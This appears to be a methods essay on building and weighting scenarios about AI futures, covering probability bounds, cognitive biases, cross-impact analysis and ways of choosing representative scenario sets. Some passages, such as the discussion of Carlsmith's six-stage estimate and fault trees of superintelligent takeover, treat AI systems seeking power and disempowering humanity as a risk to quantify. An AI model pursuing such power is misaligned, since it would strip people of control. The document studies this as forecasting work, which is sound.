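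Shell avoided giving its scenarios probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because doing so requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can write for the distant future. An analyst can complete any list by adding a group called "none of these", but it is hard to estimate how likely that group is, and harder to describe what AI systems would be doing in it.

Another option is to use probabilities within each scenario but not assign them to the scenarios themselves. Van Vuuren (2008) did this for emissions. The result is a conditional statement, such as "if the world develops in this way, emissions will probably fall between these two values". Readers still don't know how likely the world is to develop in that way.

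Some scenario writers say that their scenarios can overlap. Suppose a report gives "rapid progress" a probability of 40 per cent and "strict regulation" 35 per cent, and says that both could happen. The chance that at least one happens could then be anything from 40 to 75 per cent, depending on how much they overlap. Readers can't use these probabilities to calculate an average outcome, because they would count some futures twice. They also can't check for mistakes by adding the probabilities up, because a total above 100 per cent might be consistent. The writers could fix both problems by giving probabilities to four groups instead: rapid progress with strict regulation, each without the other, and neither.

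### How detail distorts judgement

People who read a detailed scenario tend to overestimate its probability. Morgan, who made this argument with David Keith in 2008, says each added detail makes a story seem more likely and makes it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. He therefore thinks scenarios often make people overconfident, though they are meant to broaden people's view of the future. He was troubled that a handbook chapter recommends using scenarios to win acceptance for a forecast.

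*Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a test of how detail affects professional forecasters' estimates. At a conference in 1982, they asked some forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension with or without an invasion. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the question that included the invasion and 0.14 per cent for the question that didn't mention it.

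Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But people often meet scenarios this way, one vivid story at a time. Tversky and Kahneman also found that rewording a question can reduce the error. When asked to estimate percentages in a health survey, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When asked how many men out of 100, only 25 per cent did so. An analyst could ask experts to imagine 100 futures and say how many belong in each group.

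Splitting an outcome into parts also makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support theory* (1994) by proposing that people judge the description of an event, not the event itself. In one of their experiments, students estimated that 58 per cent of deaths had natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes that added up to 73 per cent.

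People also give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault trees* (1978), using a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" 7.8 per cent. Other people saw the diagram with several major causes removed. By the first group's estimates, they should have given "all other problems" 46.8 per cent, but they gave it only 14. People will probably also give too little weight to the "none of these" group in a set of AI scenarios.

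Experts make such mistakes too. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes scenario exercises that Philip Tetlock ran with political experts. They imagined in detail how different futures might come about for Canada and Japan, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than one. The error was worst among those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, so being open-minded doesn't protect an expert from this error.

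Scaling the numbers down until they add up to 100 per cent doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a group gives 60 per cent to "no major disruption of office work" and 40 per cent to "major disruption". It then considers three kinds of disruption separately and gives each 25 per cent, so the total is 60 + 75 = 135 per cent. Scaling this down gives disruption 75 ÷ 135, or 56 per cent, instead of 40. Disruption has become the more likely outcome only because the group described it in more detail. The group should settle the two broad probabilities first, then divide the 40 per cent among the three kinds of disruption.

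### Multiplying too many stages

Multiplying probabilities guards against overrating a detailed story, but it can produce a number far too low. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gives an overall chance of 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. Silver put it at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

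A single result can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but the calculation has a flaw. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chances at later stages should rise. If he has a 50 per cent chance at the first stage and an 80 per cent chance at each of the other five, his overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16 per cent.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six stages to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from AI systems that seek power, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier stages have happened:

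| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
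| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's stage probabilities gives about 5 per cent. He avoided the simplest mistake, which is to treat the stages as independent. Critics still worry that such estimates come out too low, because people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, and several slightly low numbers multiply into a very low one. Raising only the two 65 per cent stages and the two 40 per cent stages by ten percentage points each would double the result to 11 per cent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who reviewed the report, put the risk above 75 per cent.

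Splitting a scenario into stages makes it easier to see where people disagree, since two readers can compare their probabilities stage by stage. But multiplying the probabilities of the six stages covers only futures that pass through all of them, so the product isn't an estimate of every way that AI could cause a catastrophe. An analyst who uses stages can check the answer by also estimating the probability of the final outcome directly. Listing the stages that would have to go right to avoid the outcome helps too. If these methods imply very different probabilities, the analyst needs to find out why before publishing any of them.

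### Expert weights on AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts to assign probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures. The moderate scenario falls between them. In the first results, from 2025, the average expert gave rapid progress 23 per cent and slow progress 28 per cent, leaving about half for moderate progress.

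The experts have to say which scenario will match reality best, so the three scenarios don't overlap and every future belongs to one of them. This is a clear improvement on the survey by Kilian and colleagues, in which respondents rated each level separately. But each scenario combines abilities that may not arrive together. If AI systems outperform every engineer in 2030 but write dull novels, experts could reasonably disagree about which scenario fits best. And progress far beyond the rapid scenario would still count as rapid, so the 23 per cent doesn't measure how extreme the outcome could be.

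Experts also predict what share of the panel will choose each scenario when 2030 ends, which is not quite the same as a probability. An expert who is certain that 60 per cent of the panel will choose "moderate" should answer 60. So should one who expects a unanimous verdict and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will be "moderate". Anyone who uses the weights should quote their date, since the panel's members may change their minds as new AI systems appear.

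### When to weight, rank or refrain

Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the idea that scenario writers must choose between plausibility and probability, though they describe their own proposals as tentative. An analyst can easily use both by giving probabilities to a few broad groups of scenarios and then writing a plausible story to illustrate each group, as long as readers understand that the probability belongs to the group and not to the story.

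Whether probabilities are worth assigning depends on how they will be used. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, suggests starting from the decision and working backwards. If the decision would be the same whatever the prediction, no prediction is needed. If it would change, the analyst should ask whether a precise enough prediction is possible. If it isn't, the analyst should look for a policy that works in many futures or can be carried out in stages.

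This suggests giving AI scenarios probabilities when a forecast or decision depends on them, the groups don't overlap and together cover every possibility, and experts can give reasons for their numbers. The probabilities can be rough. The ministry with the retraining scheme, for example, only needs to know whether one probability is above 20 per cent.

Ranking is better when experts agree on the order but not on the numbers. They might all consider continued growth more likely than acceleration, but give acceleration anything from 5 to 40 per cent. Even a ranking limits the probabilities, since the less likely of two exclusive outcomes can't exceed 50 per cent. Experts who can't accept even that limit could rank futures by how surprised they would be to see them. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* takes this idea from the economist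 G. L. S. Shackle. Several competing futures can all be unsurprising, so adding a new one doesn't force experts to treat the others as more surprising.

An analyst should not assign probabilities to scenarios that overlap or that serve only to test a plan against very different futures. The publisher should then state that the number of scenarios of each kind does not indicate how likely that kind is. The publisher also can't use the set to call any outcome unlikely.

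## Bounding the probability of an outcome when dependence is uncertain

Experts who agree to give probabilities usually find it easier to do so for single factors than for whole combinations. They might give fast capability growth a probability of 0.3 and wide adoption 0.6. These numbers don't determine the chance that both happen, which is 0.3 if firms adopt AI widely whenever it improves fast, and zero if they adopt it widely only when growth is slow. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.18, but that is right only if the factors are independent. Few pairs of factors in an AI table are independent, because knowing the level of one usually changes the probabilities for the other.

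An analyst who doesn't know how strongly the factors depend on one another can still work out the lowest and highest probability a combination of them could have, and then ask the experts more questions to narrow that range.

### Limits from single factors

A combination can't be more likely than the least likely of its levels, which gives the upper limit.

For the lower limit, it helps to count the futures in which something is missing. If a level has probability *p*, it is missing with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* levels is missing can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, which is *n* − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ). All the levels therefore occur together with a probability of at least 1 minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative:

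max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all together) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

These are the Fréchet limits. Some pattern of dependence produces each limit, so nobody can tighten them without more information.

Suppose the experts also give failing safeguards a probability of 0.4. The probability of fast growth, wide adoption and failing safeguards together then has a lower limit of zero, because 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.7 is negative, and an upper limit of 0.3. If the three were independent, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072.

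The gap is much larger for a long list of likely things. If ten factors each have a 0.9 chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is between 0 and 0.9, and it is 0.35 if the factors are independent. In 100 equally likely futures, each factor goes badly in ten. If those are the same ten futures for every factor, all the factors go well in the other 90, but if each factor goes badly in a different ten, there is no future in which they all go well. A forecaster who multiplies the ten numbers to get 35 per cent is making the strong assumption, perhaps without noticing, that the factors are independent.

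### Two more judgements

The experts may be able to say something about pairs. Suppose they give fast growth with wide adoption a probability of 0.25, and fast growth with failing safeguards 0.20. Let *x* be the probability of all three. The 0.3 that belongs to fast growth then divides like this:

| | Safeguards fail | Safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | *x* | 0.25 − *x* |
| Limited adoption | 0.20 − *x* | *x* − 0.15 |

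No cell can be negative, so *x* must lie between 0.15 and 0.20. This rules out the independence figure of 0.072, which is less than half of the lowest value the experts' judgements allow. Even if both of the new judgements could be wrong by 0.03 in either direction, the limits would be 0.09 and 0.23, which still exclude 0.072.

### One unknown for each combination

The same reasoning works for any table. The analyst treats the probability of each combination as an unknown. Three yes/no factors have eight combinations, so there are eight unknowns, none of them negative, and they add up to 1. Each judgement then becomes an equation or an inequality:

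- "Fast growth has a probability of 0.3" means that the four unknowns with fast growth add up to 0.3.
- "If growth is fast, wide adoption is at least 80 per cent likely" means that the unknowns with both add up to at least 0.8 times the sum of those with fast growth.
- "These two levels can't go together" sets every unknown containing the pair to zero.
- "These two levels hardly ever go together" might cap their sum at 0.02.

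The cap is a useful alternative to deleting combinations, because a group that merely doubts a pair can keep it at a low probability.

Linear programming, a standard technique that most spreadsheet programs include, finds the smallest and largest value of a weighted sum under constraints like these. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, use optimization in this way to put limits on a risk. The outcome doesn't have to be a single combination. If the analyst can say how likely the outcome is under each combination *c*, its overall probability is

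P(outcome) = sum over all combinations of P(outcome given *c*) × P(*c*)

The ministry in the previous section can use this. Its retraining scheme pays for itself if AI systems have more than a 20 per cent chance of doing over half of office work in 2030. Suppose that chance is 0.7 under fast growth and wide adoption, 0.2 under fast growth and limited adoption, 0.1 under slow growth and wide adoption, and zero otherwise. If *y* is the probability of fast growth with wide adoption, the total is

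0.7*y* + 0.2(0.3 − *y*) + 0.1(0.6 − *y*) = 0.12 + 0.4*y*

Since *y* lies between 0 and 0.3, the probability of the outcome is between 0.12 and 0.24. The scheme is worthwhile if *y* is above 0.20, which this range doesn't settle, so the ministry can ask experts whether *y* is above that level. Experts who put *y* at 0.25, which gives the outcome a probability of 0.22, should support the scheme.

Dependence matters here only because the two factors reinforce each other. Fast growth adds 0.2 to the chance of the outcome when adoption is limited and 0.6 when it is wide. If the chance under fast growth and wide adoption were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the two effects would add up, and the overall chance of the outcome would be 0.12 whatever the dependence. It is worth checking whether the effects add up before holding a workshop on how the factors are related.

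### Judgements that can't all be true

Suppose the experts now give wide adoption with failing safeguards a probability of 0.05. This contradicts their earlier judgements, which imply a probability of at least 0.15 that all three levels occur together. Wide adoption with failing safeguards must be at least as probable as that, because it occurs whenever all three levels do. No set of probabilities satisfies all the judgements, so the program reports that it can't find a solution. Checking the new judgement against only the probabilities of its two levels wouldn't reveal the problem, since they allow anything from 0 to 0.4.

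The program can't identify which judgement is wrong. The experts may have made a slip, changed what they meant by "fail" between questions, or pictured fast growth when answering one question and slow growth when answering another. Finding the cause is often more informative than the final limits, because the experts have to explain what they were imagining.

Salo and colleagues prefer to prevent clashes between judgements. Before each question, the analyst uses the program to find the lowest and highest answers that the earlier judgements allow, which here would be 0.15 and 0.40, and tells the experts this range. This saves a lot of repair work. The drawback is that later answers can't contradict the group's first ones, so the analyst should ask a second group the questions in a different order, or at least revisit the early answers.

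Judgements can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If experts overestimate the probability of a vivid pair of events, as the forecasters in 1982 did, the limits based on their judgements will be wrong too.

### Too many unknowns

The Centre for Future Generations' table needs 512 unknowns, which any laptop can handle, but the table by Kilian and colleagues would need more than fifteen million.

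Besides computing power, a shortage of judgements is a problem, because the number of unknowns grows much faster than the number of judgements. Ten yes/no factors have 1,024 combinations, but only ten single probabilities and 45 pairs. Suppose the ten factors each go well with probability 0.9, and experts say that every pair is independent. The chance that all ten go well can still be anything from 0.09 to 0.45, so independence between pairs doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities to get 0.35. The chance is 0.09 if, out of 100 equally likely futures, all ten factors go badly in one, exactly one goes badly in 90 (each factor in nine of them), and all ten go well in the other nine. Every pair is still independent in this case.

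If the experts instead give a probability of 0.85 that both factors in any given pair go well, the limits are 0.45 and 0.82. The 45 pairwise judgements remove more than half of the original range and exclude the figure that assumes independence, but the remaining range is still wide. Only judgements about three or more factors at once, or assumptions about how the whole system is connected, can narrow it further.

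### From a card game to scenario probabilities

Analysts have been trying to turn judgements about pairs of events into probabilities since the 1960s. *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) traces the idea to a game called Future, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card in the game named an uncertain event and its probability. Players rolled a die to see whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to learn how the event changed the probabilities of others.

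Many early methods of cross-impact analysis, including the one Gordon and Hayward published in 1968, were in effect computer versions of this game. They simulated many rounds and counted the results. Counting works badly for rare combinations, since one with a probability of one in 10,000 turns up about once in 10,000 rounds. (Cross-impact balance, a later relative, gives no probabilities at all.)

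Salo and colleagues start from a more exact definition. Their multiplier for two levels A and B is

C = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

The multiplier is how many times more likely A becomes once you know that B occurs. If A and B are independent, it is 1. In the example, the multiplier for fast growth and wide adoption is 0.25 ÷ 0.18, or about 1.4. It is the same in both directions, so experts need to give only one number per pair. If they give exact probabilities for the single factors, the multiplier can be used as a constraint in a linear program. If they give only ranges, the constraint multiplies unknowns together and the problem becomes harder, though Salo and colleagues solved one with commercial software.

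The definition also rules out some answers. An expert who gives wide adoption a probability of 0.6 can't say that fast growth makes it twice as likely, because that would be a probability of 1.2. If fast growth raises the probability above 0.6, slow growth must lower it.

Experts often break these rules, so Roponen and Salo developed a method that accepts inconsistent answers and looks for the probabilities that fit them best. They applied it to the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces, using 11 factors with three levels each, or 177,147 combinations. Experts scored pairs of levels from −3 to 3, representing multipliers from one third to three. One set of answers implied that stable growth in the industry would raise the probability of some levels of printing costs and lower none, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1.

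The results show that multiplication can be far off. Seven of the factors describe the world outside the armed forces. Their most likely combination came out at 8.6 per cent, but multiplying the experts' probabilities for its seven levels gives only 1.2 per cent.

The method produces one set of probabilities even when many would fit the experts' answers equally well. For example, it gives a 41 per cent chance that 3D printing will matter little for spare parts both in peacetime and in a crisis. The experts gave these two outcomes probabilities of 70 and 45 per cent, so the Fréchet limits are 15 and 45 per cent. The multipliers presumably narrow that range, but 41 per cent is a best fit, not a limit. Roponen and Salo describe a second calculation that searches among the other solutions, and a forecaster who wants limits needs to run it.

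### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that some factors affect each other only through other factors. The analyst draws an arrow from one factor to another when the second depends directly on the first, then asks for the probability of each level of a factor given the levels of the factors that point to it.

The three-factor example has a single answer if arrows run from capability growth to adoption and from capability growth to safeguards, but not between adoption and safeguards. If growth is fast, the probability of wide adoption is 0.25 ÷ 0.3 = 0.833 and the probability that safeguards fail is 0.20 ÷ 0.3 = 0.667, so the probability of all three is 0.3 × 0.833 × 0.667 = 0.167. This lies within the limits of 0.15 and 0.20, but it is a single value only because the missing arrow assumes that, once growth is known, knowing the level of adoption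 doesn't change the probability that safeguards fail. That assumption is doubtful, since wide adoption gives attackers more systems to attack.

Ten yes/no factors need 1,023 independent probabilities in general, but at most 35 if no factor has more than two arrows pointing to it. When Roponen and Salo tried to fit all the combinations at once, their computers ran out of memory at tens of thousands of combinations. With the experts' judgements about which factors were unrelated, a laptop solved the full 3D-printing case in 3.9 seconds.

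Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show both fast progress leading to strict rules and strict rules slowing progress. Analysts usually handle this by splitting each factor by period, so that progress in 2027 affects rules in 2028, and so on. This adds more factors to the network.

### Copulas

Some factors are quantities, such as growth in training compute or the share of firms using AI. A copula is a function that joins the separate probability distributions of such quantities into one joint distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends copulas for studying how failures spread through a process that uses AI at several stages, such as warehousing and delivery.

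The choice of copula strongly affects the probability that several factors are extreme together. Suppose capability growth and adoption each have a one-in-ten chance of being extremely high, and the two have a moderate positive correlation (a Kendall rank correlation of one third). The chance that both are extremely high is 1.8 per cent under a Clayton copula, 3.2 per cent under a Gaussian copula and 4.6 per cent under a Gumbel copula. Independence would give 1 per cent, and the Fréchet bounds are 0 and 10 per cent. All three copulas have the same rank correlation, so an expert's estimate of the correlation alone doesn't determine which one applies.

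In insurance or engineering, past data can help an analyst choose. Perrier notes that there is little such data on AI and proposes borrowing distributions from similar processes until there is more. This seems reasonable for a robot that picks goods off shelves, since people have run similar machines for years. It is harder to find a comparable case for how AI capability and adoption affect each other across an economy.

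In *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025) save effort by asking for one correlation per pair of factors instead of a judgement on every pair of levels. But their normal distribution implies a Gaussian copula, so it may understate the chance that several factors are extreme together, which often determines the upper end of an AI forecast.

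### Conditional question trees

A forecaster can also take the factors in sequence, estimating the probability of fast growth, then of wide adoption if growth is fast, then of safeguards failing if both happen. If the estimates are 0.3, 0.83 and 0.7, the probability that all three happen is about 0.17. This requires no assumption about independence because each estimate is conditional on the earlier outcomes, as in Carlsmith's six stages. But a full tree for ten yes/no factors requires 1,023 estimates, so forecasters have to leave most branches undeveloped and make a rough estimate for each branch they cut off.

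The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional trees to look for questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk from AI. The ministry's case shows how such a search works. With *y* at 0.25, AI systems have a 22 per cent chance of doing over half of office work. Learning whether growth is fast or slow would move this to 62 or 5 per cent. Learning about adoption would move it less on average, to 35 or 2.5 per cent. A ministry that can monitor only one factor should therefore monitor growth.

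Engineers have used related kinds of trees for longer. A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes, and an event tree traces an initial event forward to its possible consequences. Koessler and Schuett mention earlier work that used these trees to study how a superintelligent AI might take over. They suspect that the trees are too simple on their own, because a catastrophe could involve technical, economic and political factors that affect one another.

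### Whether a set is complete enough to settle a safety limit

Regulators of nuclear waste have to decide from a limited number of scenarios whether a repository is safe, sometimes over periods of up to a million years. In *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) distinguish between completeness, covering everything relevant, and comprehensiveness, covering enough to judge safety conclusively. They found no accepted test for comprehensiveness. Many safety assessments use a few scenarios based on different expert assumptions, and it is hard to say when there are enough.

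*Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) describes a test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest probability that radiation will exceed the safety threshold. If the maximum risk that the regulator tolerates lies outside this range, the scenarios are sufficient, because every probability in the range leads to the same verdict. If the tolerated maximum lies inside the range, the analyst needs more information.

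In an illustration based on a repository near the surface, the range was 0.03 to 99 per cent. A better choice of which computer simulations to run narrowed it to 3.3 to 86 per cent. This still looks hopelessly wide, but it would be enough for some decisions. If the regulator tolerated a risk of 1 per cent, the wider range would leave the question open, while the narrower one would show that the repository was unsafe. With a tolerated risk of 10 per cent, both would leave it open. (These figures don't describe the safety of a real repository.)

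The same AI scenario set can therefore be complete enough for one decision but not for another. The ministry's range of 12 to 24 per cent is enough to determine whether the probability is above 30 per cent, but not whether it is above 20 per cent.

Salo and colleagues point out that omitting combinations makes the estimated risk too low, unless the analyst compensates elsewhere. If nobody has studied what would happen in the omitted combinations, the analyst can assume that all of them lead to the outcome. If their total probability is at most 0.05, the analyst then adds 0.05 to the upper limit. This doesn't help with a factor that nobody has thought of. Tosoni and colleagues say that repeated workshops may not find such factors, partly because many workshop methods favour consensus over diversity.

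### Which judgements narrow the limits most

Salo and colleagues tested this on a repository at Dessel in Belgium, using data from Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2019), *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*. There were nine factors, including earthquakes, water flow and the condition of the concrete, and 1,152 combinations. They added judgements in three steps and recorded the highest possible probability of exceeding the safety threshold:

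| Judgements included | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Ranges for the probabilities of single factors | 0.576 |
| Also, how strongly certain linked factors depend on each other | 0.571 |
| Also, that six of the factors are almost independent | 0.427 |

The judgements about linked factors had almost no effect. Most of the reduction came from the judgement that six factors were nearly independent of one another, with multipliers between 0.995 and 1.005. Salo and colleagues say this is because there are many of these constraints and they are tight. Six factors form 15 pairs, and near-independence rules out the futures in which many things go wrong together.

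Near-independence is rarely a safe assumption for AI. A surge of investment, for example, could speed up capability growth, adoption and international rivalry at once. Engineers, by contrast, may have good reasons to treat an earthquake as unrelated to the slow chemical decay of concrete. An analyst who assumes near-independence to get a narrow range should also publish the range without that assumption.

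A judgement has no effect unless it excludes a pattern that produces one end of the range. In the three-factor example, the limits change like this:

| Judgements included | Limits for all three together |
|---|---|
| Single factors only | 0 to 0.30 |
| Fast growth with wide adoption, 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Fast growth with failing safeguards, 0.20 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Both pairs | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Both pairs, and wide adoption with failing safeguards, 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.20 |

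Neither pair that includes fast growth raises the lower limit alone, but together they raise it to 0.15. The pair without fast growth then adds nothing. At that point, changing the probability of wide adoption slightly wouldn't move either limit, but raising the probability of fast growth by 0.01 would reduce the lower limit by 0.01. Linear programming software reports these effects, usually as "shadow prices", so an analyst can see which judgements deserve more discussion.

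The analyst can also try out plausible answers to a question before asking it, and skip the question if none would change the limits. In this example, the most useful remaining question is how likely safeguards are to fail if growth is fast and adoption is wide. The earlier answers are consistent with any probability from 60 to 80 per cent. If experts can narrow that range to 65 to 75 per cent, the limits on the probability of all three together narrow to about 0.16 and 0.19.

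## Choosing a few scenarios to stand for the rest

After removing inconsistent combinations, and perhaps assigning probabilities to the rest, an analyst usually still has too many to write up. People find it hard to compare more than a handful of detailed futures, so scenario sets often contain only four or five. The 27 combinations left in the worked example can form 80,730 different sets of five. Rules for choosing a set differ mainly in what they guarantee about it, and some popular rules guarantee very little.

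### Axes, votes and clusters

The quickest rule is to pick the two factors that seem most important and uncertain, combine their extremes, and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. The writers then fill in the other factors by judgement. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) mentions a project that did this for the landscape of New England over the next 50 years. One factor ranged from local to global connections, and the other from low to high innovation and planning in the use of natural resources.

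In the worked example, crossing capability growth with adoption fails because the group has already rejected accelerating capability with limited adoption, which leaves one quadrant empty. Crossing adoption with safeguards gives four usable quadrants, but the rule doesn't require the scenarios to vary on the other three factors. The group could give all four scenarios continuing capability growth, a wide gap between open and closed models, and no compute limit, so readers would never see a future in which capability accelerates.

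Experts voting on scenarios usually judge them one at a time, so the scenarios they choose may each be popular but too similar to one another. If most of the experts are worried about open models, they may choose five scenarios about open models. One remedy is to draw up several sets of five in advance and let the experts vote on the sets.

Clustering sorts similar scenarios into groups and takes one from each. Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, describe a version by Comes and colleagues. It treats two scenarios as similar if the weighted average difference between their outcomes is below a threshold, then picks a reliable representative of each group.

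This makes it likely that every future resembles a published one, but it can cut off the ends of a range. In the first office-work example, AI systems did 10, 20, 25 or 60 per cent of the work. With a threshold of 16 percentage points, the three lower values form one group and 60 forms another. If the analyst picks 20 to represent the lower group, the published range starts at 20 instead of 10, though nobody has given a reason to exclude 10.

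### Making the scenarios as different as possible

Another approach is to measure how far apart the combinations are and choose a set that is well spread out. Tietje published an early version in 2005. Seeve and Vilkkumaa, like Eker and Kwakkel, describe it as a search for combinations that are both far apart and internally consistent.

Eker and Kwakkel use a measure from Carlsen and colleagues that scores a whole set:

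diversity = (1 − *w*) × smallest distance + *w* × average distance

Both distances are between pairs of scenarios in the set, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. Including the smallest distance is meant to prevent near-duplicates. Suppose the office-work group wants three of its four scenarios and measures distance by the difference in the share of work that AI systems do. The sets {10, 20, 60} and {10, 25, 60} have the same average distance, 33.3 points, but the smallest distance is 10 points in the first and 15 in the second, so the group picks the second.

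That choice drops the future with fast growth and limited adoption. Its value of 20 per cent is close to the 25 per cent for slow growth with wide adoption, but the two futures differ on both factors. A government might respond to the first by helping firms to use powerful systems, and to the second by preparing for progress to resume. Measuring distance by outcomes therefore suits an analyst who cares only about the outcome quantity.

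Measuring distance by the levels of the factors has a different drawback, because it can exclude a likely middle level. Suppose the group scores slowing, continuing and accelerating growth as 1, 2 and 3, scores the two levels of every other factor as 0 and 1, and looks for the four combinations with the greatest total difference between them. In the best set, capability growth slows in two scenarios and accelerates in the other two. None has continuing growth, because that level is only one point from each of the others, while slowing and accelerating are two points apart. The experts in an earlier illustration gave continuing growth a 50 per cent chance, so this set would leave out half of the probability.

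### Covering every level

Seeve and Vilkkumaa avoid this by requiring the final set to contain every level of every factor at least once. They first keep the most consistent combinations, according to the average scores of their pairs, and then look for the smallest set that covers all the levels. The set needs at least as many scenarios as the largest number of levels in any one factor. If several sets tie for smallest, their program selects the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible.

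Three factors from the Finnish electricity example illustrate this. In one set of four scenarios, each has a consistency of 2.33 on a scale up to 3. In another set, the scores are 3, 2.67, 2 and 2, which average higher. The program selects the first set because one weak scenario could make readers doubt the rest.

Capability growth has three levels in the worked example, so the smallest possible set has three scenarios. These three contain all 11 levels:

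- capability accelerates, with wide adoption, a wide gap, safeguards that mostly hold, and no compute limit;
- capability slows, with wide adoption, a narrow gap, safeguards that mostly fail, and no limit;
- capability continues, with limited adoption, a wide gap, safeguards that mostly fail, and a limit.

But these three scenarios contain only 29 of the 45 permitted pairs of levels. The missing 16 include accelerating capability with failing safeguards, which many people would consider the most worrying pair in the table. A ministry that used the three scenarios would test its plans against fast progress and against unsafe systems, but never against both at once.

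No other trio contains more pairs. Three scenarios would contain 30 pairs if none were repeated. But for each factor with two levels, at least two of the three scenarios must have the same level. There are four such factors and only three ways to choose two scenarios, so two of the scenarios must agree on at least two factors and therefore repeat a pair. Some trios contain only 24 pairs because two of their scenarios differ only in capability growth.

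### The Finnish emergency scenarios

In 2017 Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, a network of public bodies that keeps vital production and infrastructure going in a crisis, wanted scenarios for 2030. After 20 expert interviews, the project group chose ten factors with four levels each, which gives 1,048,576 combinations. Consultants scored the 720 pairs of levels from −3 to 3 and revised some scores with the client. The program then kept the 10,000 combinations with the highest average scores, just under 1 per cent of the total.

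Four of those combinations would have covered all 40 levels. But the client wanted five scenarios, including some levels that might not be in any of the 10,000 combinations. So the group dropped automatic selection and chose five by hand, using a map that shows similar combinations close together.

The map helped the group see what it was choosing, but its two dimensions captured only about 31 per cent of the variation among the combinations. Points that look close can therefore represent quite different futures, and the map hides most of the difference between the third and fifth scenarios chosen. Participants told the organizers informally that they liked being able to keep all the relevant factors instead of picking two at the start.

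One scenario with ten factors contains 45 pairs of levels, so five scenarios contain at most 225 of the 720 possible pairs, or less than a third. A set that covers every level may still leave out two developments that cause trouble when they coincide, such as a cyberattack during a conflict abroad.

### Covering every pair

An analyst can ask for more and require the set to contain every permitted pair. In the worked example, this takes seven scenarios:

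| Capability growth | Adoption | Open-model gap | Safeguards | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerates | wide | wide | hold | no |
| accelerates | wide | narrow | fail | no |
| continues | wide | narrow | fail | yes |
| continues | limited | wide | hold | no |
| slows | limited | narrow | fail | no |
| slows | wide | wide | hold | yes |
| slows | limited | wide | fail | yes |

Six scenarios would not be enough. Each level of capability growth has to appear with both kinds of gap and both states of safeguards, so it needs at least two scenarios, and a total of six allows exactly two per level. Because the group has rejected a narrow gap with working safeguards, one of the two must have a narrow gap and failing safeguards, and the other a wide gap and working safeguards. No scenario then combines a wide gap with failing safeguards, so the group needs a seventh to cover that pair.

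The rules that give a definite answer compare like this on the 27 combinations:

| Rule | Scenarios | Levels included, of 11 | Pairs included, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes, adoption and safeguards | 4 | at least 7 | at least 19 |
| Greatest total difference in levels | 4 | 10 | 32 |
| Every level | 3 | 11 | at most 29 |
| Every permitted pair | 7 | 11 | 45 |

Mathematicians call a list that contains every pair a covering array. Software testers use such lists because many faults appear only when two particular settings occur together, and testing every combination of settings would take too long.

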